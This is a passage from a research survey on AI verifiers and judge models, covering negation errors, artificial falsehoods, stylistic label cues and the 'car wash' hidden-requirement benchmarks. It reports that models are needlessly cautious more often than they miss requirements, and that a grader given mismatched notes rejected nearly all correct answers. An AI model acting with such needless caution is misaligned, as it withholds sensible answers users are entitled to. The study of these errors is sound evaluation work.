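For the eclipses, the right-hand side is 0.34, so the total error of the two scores must be at least 0.34, whatever the facts about eclipses. The actual total is 1.38. For the diagonal in a triangle (0.80 for the false claim, 0.28 for its negation), the right-hand side is only 0.08, although the total error is 1.52. Vera's scores for the triangle are nearly consistent with each other, but both favor the wrong answer. A verifier that gave every statement 0.5 would also pass the test, because the scores for a claim and its negation would always sum to 1.

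For the same reason, forcing the scores of a statement and its negation to add up to 1 doesn't help much. One way to do this is to average the statement's score with 1 minus the score of its negation. The false eclipse claim would then get 0.69 and its negation 0.31, so the verdict would still be wrong.

Vera's training did little to enforce consistency. Liu and colleagues added the contrastive loss partly to make Vera robust to variations in the input, but that loss groups statements by label rather than meaning, so it doesn't directly reward equal scores for paraphrases. Com2Sense, one of the 19 question sets, contains complementary true and false statements, but it supplied only 804 of about 200,000 statement groups.

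Testing Vera on a paraphrase without the word "impossible", such as "A triangle has no diagonals", would help to tell whether its error on the triangle statement came from the geometry or from that word.

### Knowing that lions don't live in the ocean

Models might make errors on negation because they lack negative knowledge, which people seldom write down. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Say What You Mean!* with 4,000 facts from ConceptNet, a large collection of everyday knowledge. Half were positive and half were negative, such as "lions don't live in the ocean". In one task, the model answered a yes/no question ("Do lions live in the ocean?"). In the other, it had to write a true sentence from the keywords "lion, located at, ocean", which meant deciding whether to include a "not". Many models answered "no" to the question but wrote "Lions live in the ocean."

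The table shows how often four models were right about the negative facts. The examples are solved cases in the prompt, half positive and half negative.

| Model | Yes/no question, 2 examples (%) | Sentence, 2 examples (%) | Sentence, 10 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) | 81.0 | 15.9 | 28.2 |
| Codex | 81.7 | 38.0 | 68.8 |
| InstructGPT (latest version tested) | 81.3 | 58.1 | 73.6 |
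| ChatGPT | 82.0 | 69.8 | 78.4 |

Given two examples, the same models wrote correct sentences for 90% to 98% of the positive facts, so they mostly erred by leaving out the "not".

Chen and colleagues found two likely causes. One is how often words appear together. In an analysis by word frequency, the three best models did worst on negative facts whose words often appear together. For example, "worms" and "birds" occur in many of the same sentences, and models tended to write that worms can eat birds. This resembles the effect of related words on sentence probability. The other likely cause is reporting bias, since text contains few negative statements of this kind. With five positive examples in the prompt, increasing the number of negative examples from five to fifteen helped the model write more correct negative sentences without making it worse at positive ones.

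Reasoning first also made Codex more accurate on negative facts, but less accurate on positive ones. When prompts with two examples had it write down a related fact, such as "lions live on land", before its sentence, its accuracy rose from 38.0% to 53.7% on negative facts and fell from 96.6% to 92.9% on positive facts.

Rezaei and Reformat (2023), in *Negated Complementary Commonsense using Large Language Models*, describe a similar problem with negated questions. A right answer is of the type the question asks for but would be wrong if the question weren't negated. For the invented example "Which animal can't fly?", "horse" is right, but "table" is wrong because a table isn't an animal. Models tended to give plausible answers when the question called for impossible ones, though instructions and worked examples that included the reasoning helped.

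The yes/no column is the relevant one for a verifier, and it is fairly reassuring. But Chen and colleagues removed the negation from every question. They asked whether lions live in the ocean instead of whether the sentence "Lions do not live in the ocean" is true. The 82% therefore measures knowledge of negative facts, and a model could have that knowledge and still misread the "not" in a statement it has to score.

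A negative word doesn't always make a statement negative, either. In *Can large language models generate salient negative statements?*, Arnaout and Razniewski (2023) asked ChatGPT for negative statements about 50 people, places and everyday concepts. An expert judged 60% of them correct, or 66% when the prompt included a definition and examples. Without the definition and examples, 11% of the statements contained a negative word but had a positive meaning, such as "Lebanon isn't devoid of historical sites". Human writers produced more of these (14%), and only 69% of their statements were correct, so the errors are partly due to the task itself. A verifier that treats "isn't" as a sign of denial would misjudge such sentences.

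All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. The gap between answering and writing was 65 points for Flan-T5 but only 12 for ChatGPT, a difference Chen and colleagues tentatively attribute to training on human feedback. Current models probably do better still, but these results don't show by how much.

### Artificial falsehoods

A verifier has to learn from both true and false statements, but collections of everyday knowledge contain few false ones. *UnCommonSense* (Arnaout, Razniewski and colleagues, 2022) reports that less than 2% of ConceptNet's statements are negative. A statement can't be assumed false just because a collection omits it. For example, Ascent, another such collection, has no entry stating that elephants have eyes.

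Vera's supposed falsehoods, made by random swapping, are easy to spot and sometimes true. Arnaout and colleagues measured the trade-off between these two faults. For each of 200 concepts, crowd workers judged two supposedly false statements from each of several methods. One method picked any statement that the collection didn't contain. Only 7% of its statements were actually true, but nearly all were nonsense, such as that rabbits are related to bribery.

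The researchers' own method produces harder falsehoods. For "elephant", it finds comparable animals, such as tigers, lions and horses, and lists what the collection records about them but not about elephants. It drops anything too similar to a recorded fact about elephants. It also uses BERT, a small language model, to fill in the missing subject of a sentence such as "... eat grass", and drops the statement if "elephant" is among the model's top predictions. Finally, it ranks the remaining statements by how many of the comparable animals share the property. One result is the statement "elephants can jump", which is false, although tigers and horses can jump.

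These intended falsehoods were much more informative, but 25% of them were true. Without the plausibility checks, 49% were true. The workers agreed only moderately about what was true, partly because some statements were opinions, so these percentages are rough.

A BERT-based classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones reached 75.9% accuracy when the false training statements were nonsensical and 79.6% when they came from UnCommonSense. It apparently learned more from the harder UnCommonSense falsehoods, even though they were more often mislabeled.

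The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the verifier can recognise the statements that carry them. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the artificial falsehoods are true. Vera's binary loss gives the true statement in a group the same total weight as its false siblings together. For each unit of true statements labeled true, there are then $\varepsilon$ units of true statements labeled false. If the verifier can't tell these two kinds apart, it minimises its loss by giving both the share that carries the label "true":

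$$s = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.07$ this is 0.93, and with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ it is 0.80. The verifier becomes less confident about true statements but still accepts them.

Swapping the subject of a true statement can produce another true statement that few people would write, as when "rivers flow downhill" becomes "honey flows downhill". Such statements enter the training data almost entirely through swaps, which are labelled "false", so almost all of them are mislabelled. A verifier that recognises unusual combinations of words will learn to reject them, and more training data made in the same way would strengthen this tendency. This may be one source of the false rejects of unusual truths, though nobody has measured how much it contributes in Vera.

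Subject swaps probably don't teach a verifier much about negation either. If the original statement is affirmative, the false copy is too, so the verifier can't learn from the pair how "not" changes whether a statement is true.

### Chefs, workers and knitting

Porada, Suleman and colleagues, in *Modeling Event Plausibility with Consistent Conceptual Abstraction*, trained a verifier entirely on random swaps and looked at how it generalised. They extracted about 539,000 different events from Wikipedia, such as "passenger rides bus", and replaced the subject, the object or both with random words to get less plausible ones, such as "bus rides bus". RoBERTa, a small language model, learned to tell the two kinds apart. It then gave these scores to events of the form "an X knits a Y":

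| | Clothing | Shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Worker | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Chef | 0.98 | 0.42 |

The verifier scored "chef knits clothing" as almost certainly true and "worker knits shirt" as almost certainly false, even though chefs are workers and shirts are clothing. If the score measured whether an event can happen, "worker knits shirt" would score at least as high as "chef knits shirt", because any chef who knits a shirt is a worker who knits one.

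Plausibility doesn't follow such a strict rule. Porada and colleagues point out that a shoebox could plausibly hold a baby, but "a person fits inside a shoebox" sounds implausible, although babies are people. They therefore tested only whether the score usually keeps moving in the same direction as terms become more general. It should fall, for example, from "bird flies" to "animal flies" to "organism flies". They took every three neighbouring terms and counted how often the middle term scored higher or lower than both of the others. For the trained verifier, this happened 52% of the time on one test set and 51% on the other. With random scores it would happen 67% of the time, so the verifier's scores were only somewhat smoother than chance.

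Giving the verifier the more general terms as extra input didn't help. A rule that gives each event the highest score among the event and its more general versions did help. Applied to the six scores above, the rule would raise "worker knits shirt" from 0.06 to 0.53, the score of "person knits shirt". A verifier trained with this rule separated plausible from implausible events better, raising the AUC from 0.64 to 0.67 on one test set and from 0.67 to 0.74 on the other.

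Consistency helped here because it extended knowledge about common cases to rarer ones, but it can extend that knowledge too far. Porada and colleagues note that a person can give birth but a man can't, and a rule that takes the maximum can give the second event the first event's high score. The rule therefore reduces false rejects but risks more false accepts. RoBERTa dates from 2019, and today's judge models were trained on far more text about chefs and workers, so the knitting scores are weak evidence about how today's models generalise.

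### Guessing the label from the style

True and false statements in a data set may also differ in style, and a verifier can then learn the style instead of the facts. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences in the newer version of TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. This version pairs each of 790 questions with one correct and one incorrect answer.

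The researchers described each answer by six features unrelated to its content: whether it opens with a negation, how many negative words it contains, how often it hedges with words like "probably", how many words it has, their average length, and how varied they are. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these features into a probability, then predicted which answers were correct without using the questions. On pairs it had not been trained on, it was right 68.9% of the time, with an AUC of 0.715.

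Most of this came from negation. "No" appears in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, and "nothing" in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC fell to 0.592. Negation is naturally more common in correct answers on a test about misconceptions, because the right answer to a question like "What happens if you break a mirror?" is likely to be "nothing". The labels are correct, but the pattern doesn't hold for statements in general.

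The same six features gave very different results on other test sets. On HaluEval QA, a collection of correct and made-up answers, the AUC was 0.973. The made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, so word count alone is nearly enough to tell them apart. HaluBench, a later benchmark, has the same problem because 10,000 of its 14,900 items come from HaluEval QA. The AUC was only 0.509 on PIQA, which covers everyday physical tasks, and 0.542 on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions.

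Vera was trained on both PIQA and OpenBookQA, so at least part of its training material is nearly free of these particular cues. Namjoo and colleagues didn't check Vera's artificial falsehoods. Swapping the subject to make a falsehood leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, so length and negation are probably weak cues there, although the odd combination of words may be a strong one.

To clean TruthfulQA, the researchers removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern. For pair $i$ and feature $f$, let $\Delta_{i,f}$ be the correct answer's value minus the incorrect answer's, in standard deviations, and let $\bar{\Delta}_f$ be the average of these gaps over all pairs. Let $\beta_f$ be the weight that the regression gives the feature. The pair's contribution is

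$$b_i = \sum_{f} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta_{i,f}\,\bar{\Delta}_f > 0\}$$

The last factor is 1 if the pair's gap points in the same direction as the average gap and 0 otherwise. A pair gets a high $b_i$ if its correct answer has many negatives and its incorrect answer has none. The procedure removes the pair with the highest $b_i$, refits the regression and repeats until the AUC is no higher than 0.53. It then puts back any pair that doesn't push the AUC above 0.53 again.

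The cleaning left 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the regression was right 52.2% of the time. Fourteen language models ranked in much the same order on the cleaned set as on the full one (a rank correlation of 0.915, where 1 means identical order). Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, so the cleaning changed the ranking only slightly more than dropping pairs at random would. The cleaned set may still contain other cues, since the procedure checks for only six.

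The audit proves that one can score well above chance on some truth benchmarks without any knowledge of the world, but not that any particular verifier does so. A verifier's score of 69% on TruthfulQA might come from counting negatives, or from knowledge such as the fact that breaking a mirror has no effect on one's luck.

To test this, Namjoo and colleagues reversed the cues. They had a language model write 131 new pairs about misconceptions in which the true answer is a short, plain assertion and the false one is longer, hedged and opens with a negation. For example, the true answer about whether juice cleanses detox the body is that healthy organs remove toxins continuously, while the false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". They also had the model write 131 pairs on neutral topics without shaping the style.

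They then trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine small models, once with all of TruthfulQA and once with the cleaned set. The table shows how often each classifier picked the true answer; guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Cues reversed, full training set (%) | Cues reversed, cleaned set (%) | Ordinary style, full training set (%) | Ordinary style, cleaned set (%) |
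|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 45.0 | 63.4 | 61.1 |
| BGE-large | 34.4 | 45.8 | 64.9 | 60.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3 | 51.9 | 67.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 57.3 | 61.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8 | 63.4 | 66.4 | 63.4 |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8 | 73.3 | 53.4 | 48.1 |
| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 63.4 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 64.1 |

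With the full training set, five of the nine classifiers did worse than guessing on pairs with reversed cues. Llama's classifier chose the false answer almost three times in four. Training on the cleaned set raised the accuracy of eight classifiers, five of them by a statistically significant amount. Training on a random subset of the same size didn't help Llama's classifier (24.2% accuracy), so the improvement came from which pairs the researchers removed rather than how many. Accuracy on the pairs in ordinary style didn't change significantly for any of the nine.

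Style doesn't explain all the errors, since Llama's classifier still did slightly worse than guessing after the cleaning, perhaps because the false answers state popular beliefs or because six features don't cover every cue. Some of the false answers also have contorted wording. An automatic check found that the rewriting had changed the false answer's claim in 40 of the 111 pairs written with the final instructions, although the researchers verified every pair themselves.

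The classifiers resemble Vera's final layer, but Vera's training also adjusted the underlying model and used far more data. The effect of a cue also depends on the training data. A model trained on TruthfulQA learns to associate negation with truth, while Chen and colleagues cite several studies of other data sets in which negation is associated with the label "contradiction". The word "not" could therefore raise a claim's score in one verifier and lower it in another.

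The study provides only indirect evidence about current judge models. Namjoo and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to screen the pairs with reversed cues, and it confidently confirmed the intended labels for about nine in ten of the pairs written with the final instructions. This suggests that the style seldom caused errors. However, the researchers always asked the model whether the first answer was true and the second false, which revealed the intended labels.

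## Missing an unstated physical requirement

A plan can fail because of a requirement that nobody mentioned. In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this mistake as the starting point for three experiments on how models handle hidden requirements.

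The right answer is to drive, and reaching it takes three small inferences. The car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned. It is presumably at home with its owner, although the question doesn't say so. An owner who walks leaves it behind. None of this needs special knowledge, but the only number in the question is the distance, 50 metres, which would be a good reason to walk to almost anywhere else.

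In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Five models chose "drive" every time and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% chose "drive". Some models gave the right answer for a bad reason. Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose "drive" in four of its ten runs on the grounds that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes emissions.

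A model answering the question has to identify the requirement unprompted, whereas a verifier has to decide whether a given answer, such as "Walk, because it's only 50 metres", would work. That may be easier, because the verifier can follow one plan to its end and find that the car is still at home. But a verifier that checks only the most prominent part of a claim, as some document checkers do, would accept this answer because its stated reason is true. Apart from one experiment on graders, the evidence below concerns answering, so it bears on verifiers only indirectly.

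### How far a model would walk

Li and colleagues first measured how the answer changes with distance. They used seven open models, whose probabilities they could read directly, and scored an immediate answer, with no room for reasoning. The score at distance $d$ is

$$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk} \mid d) - \log p(\text{drive} \mid d)$$

A positive score means that "walk" is more probable than "drive". At 2.2, for example, it is about nine times as probable. The researchers varied the distance to the car wash, and to a coffee shop, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Walking to the coffee shop makes sense if it is near.

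If the requirement settled the matter, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance, and Li and colleagues would expect a flat curve. If the requirement were only one consideration among others, the car-wash curve would have the same shape as the coffee curve but sit lower by some amount $\delta$:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) - \delta$$

The table shows the scores at 10 metres and the shortest tested distance at which each model preferred to drive.

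| Model | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Drives for coffee from | Drives to car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.8 | 11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

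The requirement lowered the score in all seven models, but in six of them not by enough to outweigh a short distance. Qwen3-32B, for instance, still favoured walking to a car wash a kilometre away. Results were similar for filling a tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop. For all three errands, the car-wash-type curve and the coffee curve correlated at 0.80 or higher in every model.

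That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, since any two curves that fall with distance will correlate. The shift isn't very constant either. For Qwen3-4B, it is 13.9 at 10 metres but averages 10.1. GPT-OSS-120B correctly preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but Li and colleagues don't credit it with applying the requirement, because its curve also falls with distance and it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. A falling curve alone doesn't prove that the model failed to apply the requirement, because a long distance is another good reason to drive. But their interpretation fits the model's other results, since it answered the original question correctly in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs and did badly on similar questions in the next experiment.

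### Five kinds of requirement

Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, to measure how common such mistakes are. In 142 of the prompts, an unstated requirement rules out the tempting answer. Fourteen models each gave ten free-form answers to every prompt, and a judge model, Qwen3-32B, graded them.

| What the requirement concerns | Example | Average accuracy (%) |
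|---|---|---|
| Presence | the car must be at the car wash | 61.5 |
| Capability | nobody can carry a sofa on foot | 91.0 |
| Validity | a car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3 |
| Scope | a petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9 |
| Procedure | the shop must be open | 81.7 |

The models were right 84.2% of the time overall, so the car wash is an unusually hard case. Presence was the hardest category for 12 of the 14 models. Scores in that category ranged from 29% for Llama 4 Scout to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-OSS-120B at 32%. Stronger cues toward the wrong answer also made mistakes more likely. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy was 70% with the strongest cue (such as a very short distance), 76% with a medium one and 84% with a weak one.

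Some labels are disputable. The validity example conflicts with the tyre-shop question in the distance experiment, where the answer labelled correct was to drive to the shop on the flat tyre.

HOB also contains 141 rewritten prompts in which the requirement no longer applies, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. Average accuracy on these was lower, at 73.9%, which suggests that some models favoured the cautious answer whether or not the requirement applied. But the rewrites often changed much more than the requirement. Only 4 of the 100 pairs the researchers audited were close enough in length and wording to count as minimal pairs.

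### CORE-100 and selectivity

Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios in which a small edit removes the requirement and reverses the sensible choice. One edit only changes "couch" to "lamp". A language model drafted the texts, but people decided which to keep. Five raters judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario. At least four of the five had to prefer the same action, and two auditors had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers fixed these rules before they queried any model, but they had relaxed the standard for natural wording because the original standard would have excluded nearly everything.

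They score a model by its selectivity. Call the action that respects the requirement (driving, in the car-wash case) the cautious choice. Let $p_A$ be how often the model makes that choice when the requirement holds, and $p_R$ how often it makes it when the requirement is gone. Then

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

GPT-5.4 made the cautious choice 92% of the time when it was necessary and 31% of the time when it wasn't, so its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. A model that always makes the cautious choice has $p_A = p_R = 1$ and therefore zero selectivity, but it would score 100% on a test that contains only scenarios where the requirement holds.

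One can calculate how much such a one-sided test flatters a model. Accuracy over both versions is the average of $p_A$ and $1 - p_R$, which equals $(1+S)/2$. The one-sided score exceeds it by

$$p_A - \frac{1+S}{2} = \frac{p_R - (1 - p_A)}{2}$$

The score on the one-sided test exceeds the score on both versions together by half the difference between the rate of needless caution and the rate of missed requirements. For GPT-5.4, the gap is about 0.11, with scores of 0.92 and 0.81 respectively.

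The same measure works for a verifier: the share of false statements it rejects minus the share of true statements it rejects. Vera rejected 74% of ChatGPT's mistakes and 7% of their corrections, for a score of 0.67.

The table gives results for ten models, each of which answered every version seven times. The last column covers only the 16 scenarios with a presence requirement.

| Model | Cautious when needed (%) | Cautious when not needed (%) | Selectivity | Cautious when needed, presence only (%) |
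|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 0.88 | 96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96 | 12 | 0.84 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 0.83 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 0.82 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99 | 19 | 0.80 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 23 | 0.71 | 69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90 | 25 | 0.65 | 60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87 | 24 | 0.64 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 0.61 | 47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 0.41 | 28 |

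All ten models were needlessly cautious more often than they missed a requirement, so a one-sided test that counts only missed requirements would make them all look better. It would also change their ranking, since Claude Opus 4.6 comes first on the one-sided score but fourth on selectivity. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro exceeded the human raters' selectivity of 0.87, but the human figure is optimistic because the same ratings were used to decide which scenarios to keep.

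Needless caution was about equally common for all five kinds of requirement, but the models missed requirements mainly when these concerned presence. GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the presence requirements but none of the others. Stating the requirement outright in another version of each scenario helped the models that had missed it most often. Llama 4 Scout made the right choice 16 percentage points more often with the requirement stated than with an irrelevant clause added.

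Selectivity weights both errors equally, which won't suit every use. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card can still buy it, but someone who walks to a car wash has to go back for the car. A user who mainly wants to avoid plans that fail could reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6, which missed no requirement in any scenario, to the more selective DeepSeek R1.

### A grader that knows the requirement

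The most direct evidence about verifiers comes from a smaller experiment in the same paper. Researchers often tell a judge model what each question is meant to test, and it is convenient to use the same notes for both versions of a scenario. Li and colleagues tested the effect of reusing the notes this way. They had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers from CORE-100, 120 for each of four versions: requirement present, requirement removed, requirement stated outright, and an irrelevant clause added. The answers were multiple-choice, so the researchers already knew which were right.

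The grader marked every answer twice. One set of instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the model's response. The other also included the notes for the original scenario, which gave the requirement (for example, that a drive-through requires a vehicle) and the tempting answer.

Without the notes, the grader was right about all 480 answers. With them, it was right about all 360 answers to the three versions in which the requirement held, but only 25 of the 120 answers where the requirement was gone. It marked 95 of the 96 correct answers among those 120 as wrong.

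Since it also marked the 24 incorrect answers as wrong, it rejected 119 of the 120. Its own selectivity on these answers was

$$\frac{24}{24} - \frac{95}{96} \approx 0.01$$

Anyone who relied on this grader would conclude that models were needlessly cautious 99% of the time, when the true figure in this sample was 20%. Testing the grader on ordinary questions, where the requirement holds, would have found no errors.

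The notes were in effect wrong for the edited questions, but the grader followed them anyway. This is nearly the reverse of the earlier finding that some judges override a reference answer that conflicts with their own. The notes named both the requirement and the tempting answer, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It also used only one judge model. Still, a verifier that works from a fixed list of requirements could make the same error on any case the list doesn't cover.

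The perfect score without the notes provides limited reassurance because the grader was given the correct answer and only had to compare. A commonsense verifier has no answer key, so it would have to detect on its own that the car is missing. The experiment doesn't test whether GPT-5.4 would do so.

The grading of HOB may have had a milder form of this problem. Its judge also saw notes, but the notes for rewritten prompts stated that the requirement no longer applied. Two people who re-marked a sample agreed with the judge on 87% and 75% of the answers to rewritten prompts, and on 89% to 97% of the answers to other prompts. Some of the needless caution in HOB could therefore be grading error. CORE-100 avoids this by using a fixed rule, not a model, to read each choice.

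### Knowing a fact and applying it

A model that misses a requirement has usually learned the relevant fact. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that hide an impossible premise among numbers. One request is for the number of trips needed to carry 300 kilograms of sand in a funnel whose outlet must stay open. A model passes only if it points out the problem and doesn't go on to calculate. Of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 passed the most requests (55%), followed by GPT-5.5 (46%), and the weakest model passed 9%. Models passed less often when a request contained more numbers.

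These rates don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, since Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong model had failed during development. The test is also stricter than a verifier's task, which is only to point out the problem. Many failures were replies that mentioned the problem but did the calculation anyway (44% of all GLM-5.1 replies, for example).

Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models, replaced the request with a bare statement of the premise, and asked whether it was physically realistic. The models answered correctly 90% to 97% of the time. The task is close to a verifier's, and the result suggests that the models have the relevant knowledge. But the researchers retested only cases in which the model had already detected the problem. The bare statement also singles out the impossible part, which a verifier that receives the whole plan must find.

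In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) looked for the same gap inside two open models. Probes of the models' internal states distinguished prompts with a hidden requirement from prompts without one, with 94.5% accuracy for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. The probes may have partly picked up differences in wording, so the researchers also copied the internal state from a prompt that stated the requirement into the model's run on a prompt that left it unstated. In Qwen3-14B, the preference for the right answer rose from 1.4 to 7.8 on the same kind of log scale as in the distance experiment. In GPT-OSS-20B, it hardly changed. The copied state might have carried the answer rather than the requirement, but the difference between the models suggests that one remedy may not suit every model.

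### Prompts that ask for the requirement

If a model has the relevant knowledge, a better prompt might help it use that knowledge. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, without special instructions, answered "drive" in 0 of 20 attempts at the car-wash question. Facts about the user, including where the car was parked, raised this to 6 of 20. Instructions to set out the situation, task, action and result, in that order, raised it to 17 of 20. In all 17 successes, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it had described the task as getting the person there.

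Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the same instructions on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model answered correctly in all 100 attempts when given the instructions alone. When they were placed inside the 60-line prompt of a commercial interview-coaching product, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 attempts with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo blames other lines in that prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", that encourage the model to answer before it reasons. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk" and then explained that the car had to be driven there.

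That explanation is plausible, but Jo didn't test it by removing those lines. The follow-up also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 with no instructions, so the newer model might have done well without them. Both studies used only one question, whose correct answer is "drive", so a prompt that made the model say "drive" to everything would have scored just as well.

Li and colleagues tested similar prompts on both versions of the CORE-100 scenarios, with four models. The prompts were to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, and to break the goal into steps. Breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04, the only statistically reliable gain among the 12 combinations of model and prompt. The estimated change in selectivity was negative for six of the 12.

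The fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's performance barely changed in cases where the requirement held, but the model was needlessly cautious 31 percentage points more often in cases where it didn't. Selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, a drop that a test using only cases where the requirement held would have missed.

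On HOB, listing the conditions raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%, with gains both where the requirement held and where it didn't. On CORE-100, however, the same prompt lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity by 0.04. Llama 4 Scout's HOB total also rose, from 51.2% to 57.8%, but its score where the requirement held fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. Its whole gain came from other prompts, so the average hid a decline in what the prompt was meant to improve.

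However, CORE-100 may understate how well these prompts work. It asks for the choice on the first line of the reply, and the prompts were added before that same question. A model that doesn't reason privately first would have to choose before listing any conditions, and Jo blames this ordering for the failures in the coaching product. DeepSeek R1, the only model that improved, does reason first. But so does GPT-OSS-120B, and its selectivity fell by 0.06 with the prompt that helped DeepSeek R1.

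In their paper on internal states, Li and colleagues report much greater harm from the same kinds of prompt. When GPT-5.4 had to list conditions, its accuracy without the requirement fell by 45 percentage points, compared with 5 on CORE-100. The scenarios differed, and the answers were graded by a judge model rather than a fixed rule, so grading errors may explain much of the gap. One of the paper's tables also lists an accuracy of −0.02, which is impossible. The 5-point drop is therefore more credible.

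Wu and colleagues had more success with an instruction to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions allow the task. The instruction raised GLM-5.1's pass rate from 26% to 57% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13% to 43%. But every one of their requests contains an impossible premise, so a model that objected to everything would pass them all. Some or all of the gains may come from indiscriminate objection, and measuring how much would require a matching set of feasible requests.

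### Newer models

Results on more recent models come mostly from single attempts at the original question. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks made 51 such attempts in consumer chat products in May 2026, and 21 failed. In OpenAI's own app, GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 failed with reasoning off and passed with it on, while GPT-5.4 failed both ways. Claude Opus 4.7 passed. Claude Opus 4.8 also answered "drive" and gave the right reason in the *AI Roundtable Poll* by Opper, a company that provides access to many models. But in a larger, undated Opper poll, 36 of 49 votes were for walking.

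None of these tests covers the models that the leading developers released in autumn 2026. Those models very probably answer the car wash question correctly, since by July Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the right choice in every CORE-100 scenario that required something to be present. The question has also circulated widely online since February, so a new model may have learned the answer. A fairer test would use an unfamiliar errand and include a version without the requirement, because on such versions in CORE-100 those two models were needlessly cautious 18% and 17% of the time.

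## Judging whether a filmed event obeys physics

Text-to-video models, or generators, turn a written prompt into a short film. The film can look convincing and still show water pouring into a glass that never fills. Checking films by eye is slow, so developers use vision models, which receive frames from the film and a question about it. These judges either grade finished films or supply a training signal. In *PhyCo* (2026), a generator learns from a vision model's yes/no answers to questions such as whether an object moves in the direction of the force. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) uses physical plausibility as one of six rewards. If the judge accepts impossible events, its signal does not train the generator to avoid them.

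A single frame may be enough to recognise a leaping dolphin, but judging whether the leap is physically possible requires comparing frames. *PhyDetEx* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) describes a generated clip in which a dolphin hangs above the sea at a nearly constant height. Two vision models took it for an ordinary leap. Any one frame would fit that reading, but across the frames the dolphin never comes down.

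The claim "this event is physically possible" is false if any part of the clip violates physics, so a judge has to check the whole clip before accepting the claim. Most judges are given only a sample of frames. Eight frames spread evenly over five seconds are about 0.7 seconds apart, which is long enough for a cup to vanish and reappear between frames.

### Real clips and their impossible twins

Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TRAVL*, built a test called ImplausiBench from 150 real clips. They paired each clip with a generated video that starts from the same frame but then breaks physics, for example by showing an object levitate, disappear or pass through something solid. They asked each model whether the events looked real or implausible, and why, and people graded the answers.

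A judge that called every clip real would score 100% on the real clips and 0% on the impossible ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% and 41.3%, GPT-4o scored 84.7% and 32.7%, and the open model Qwen2.5-VL scored 96.7% and 18.7%.

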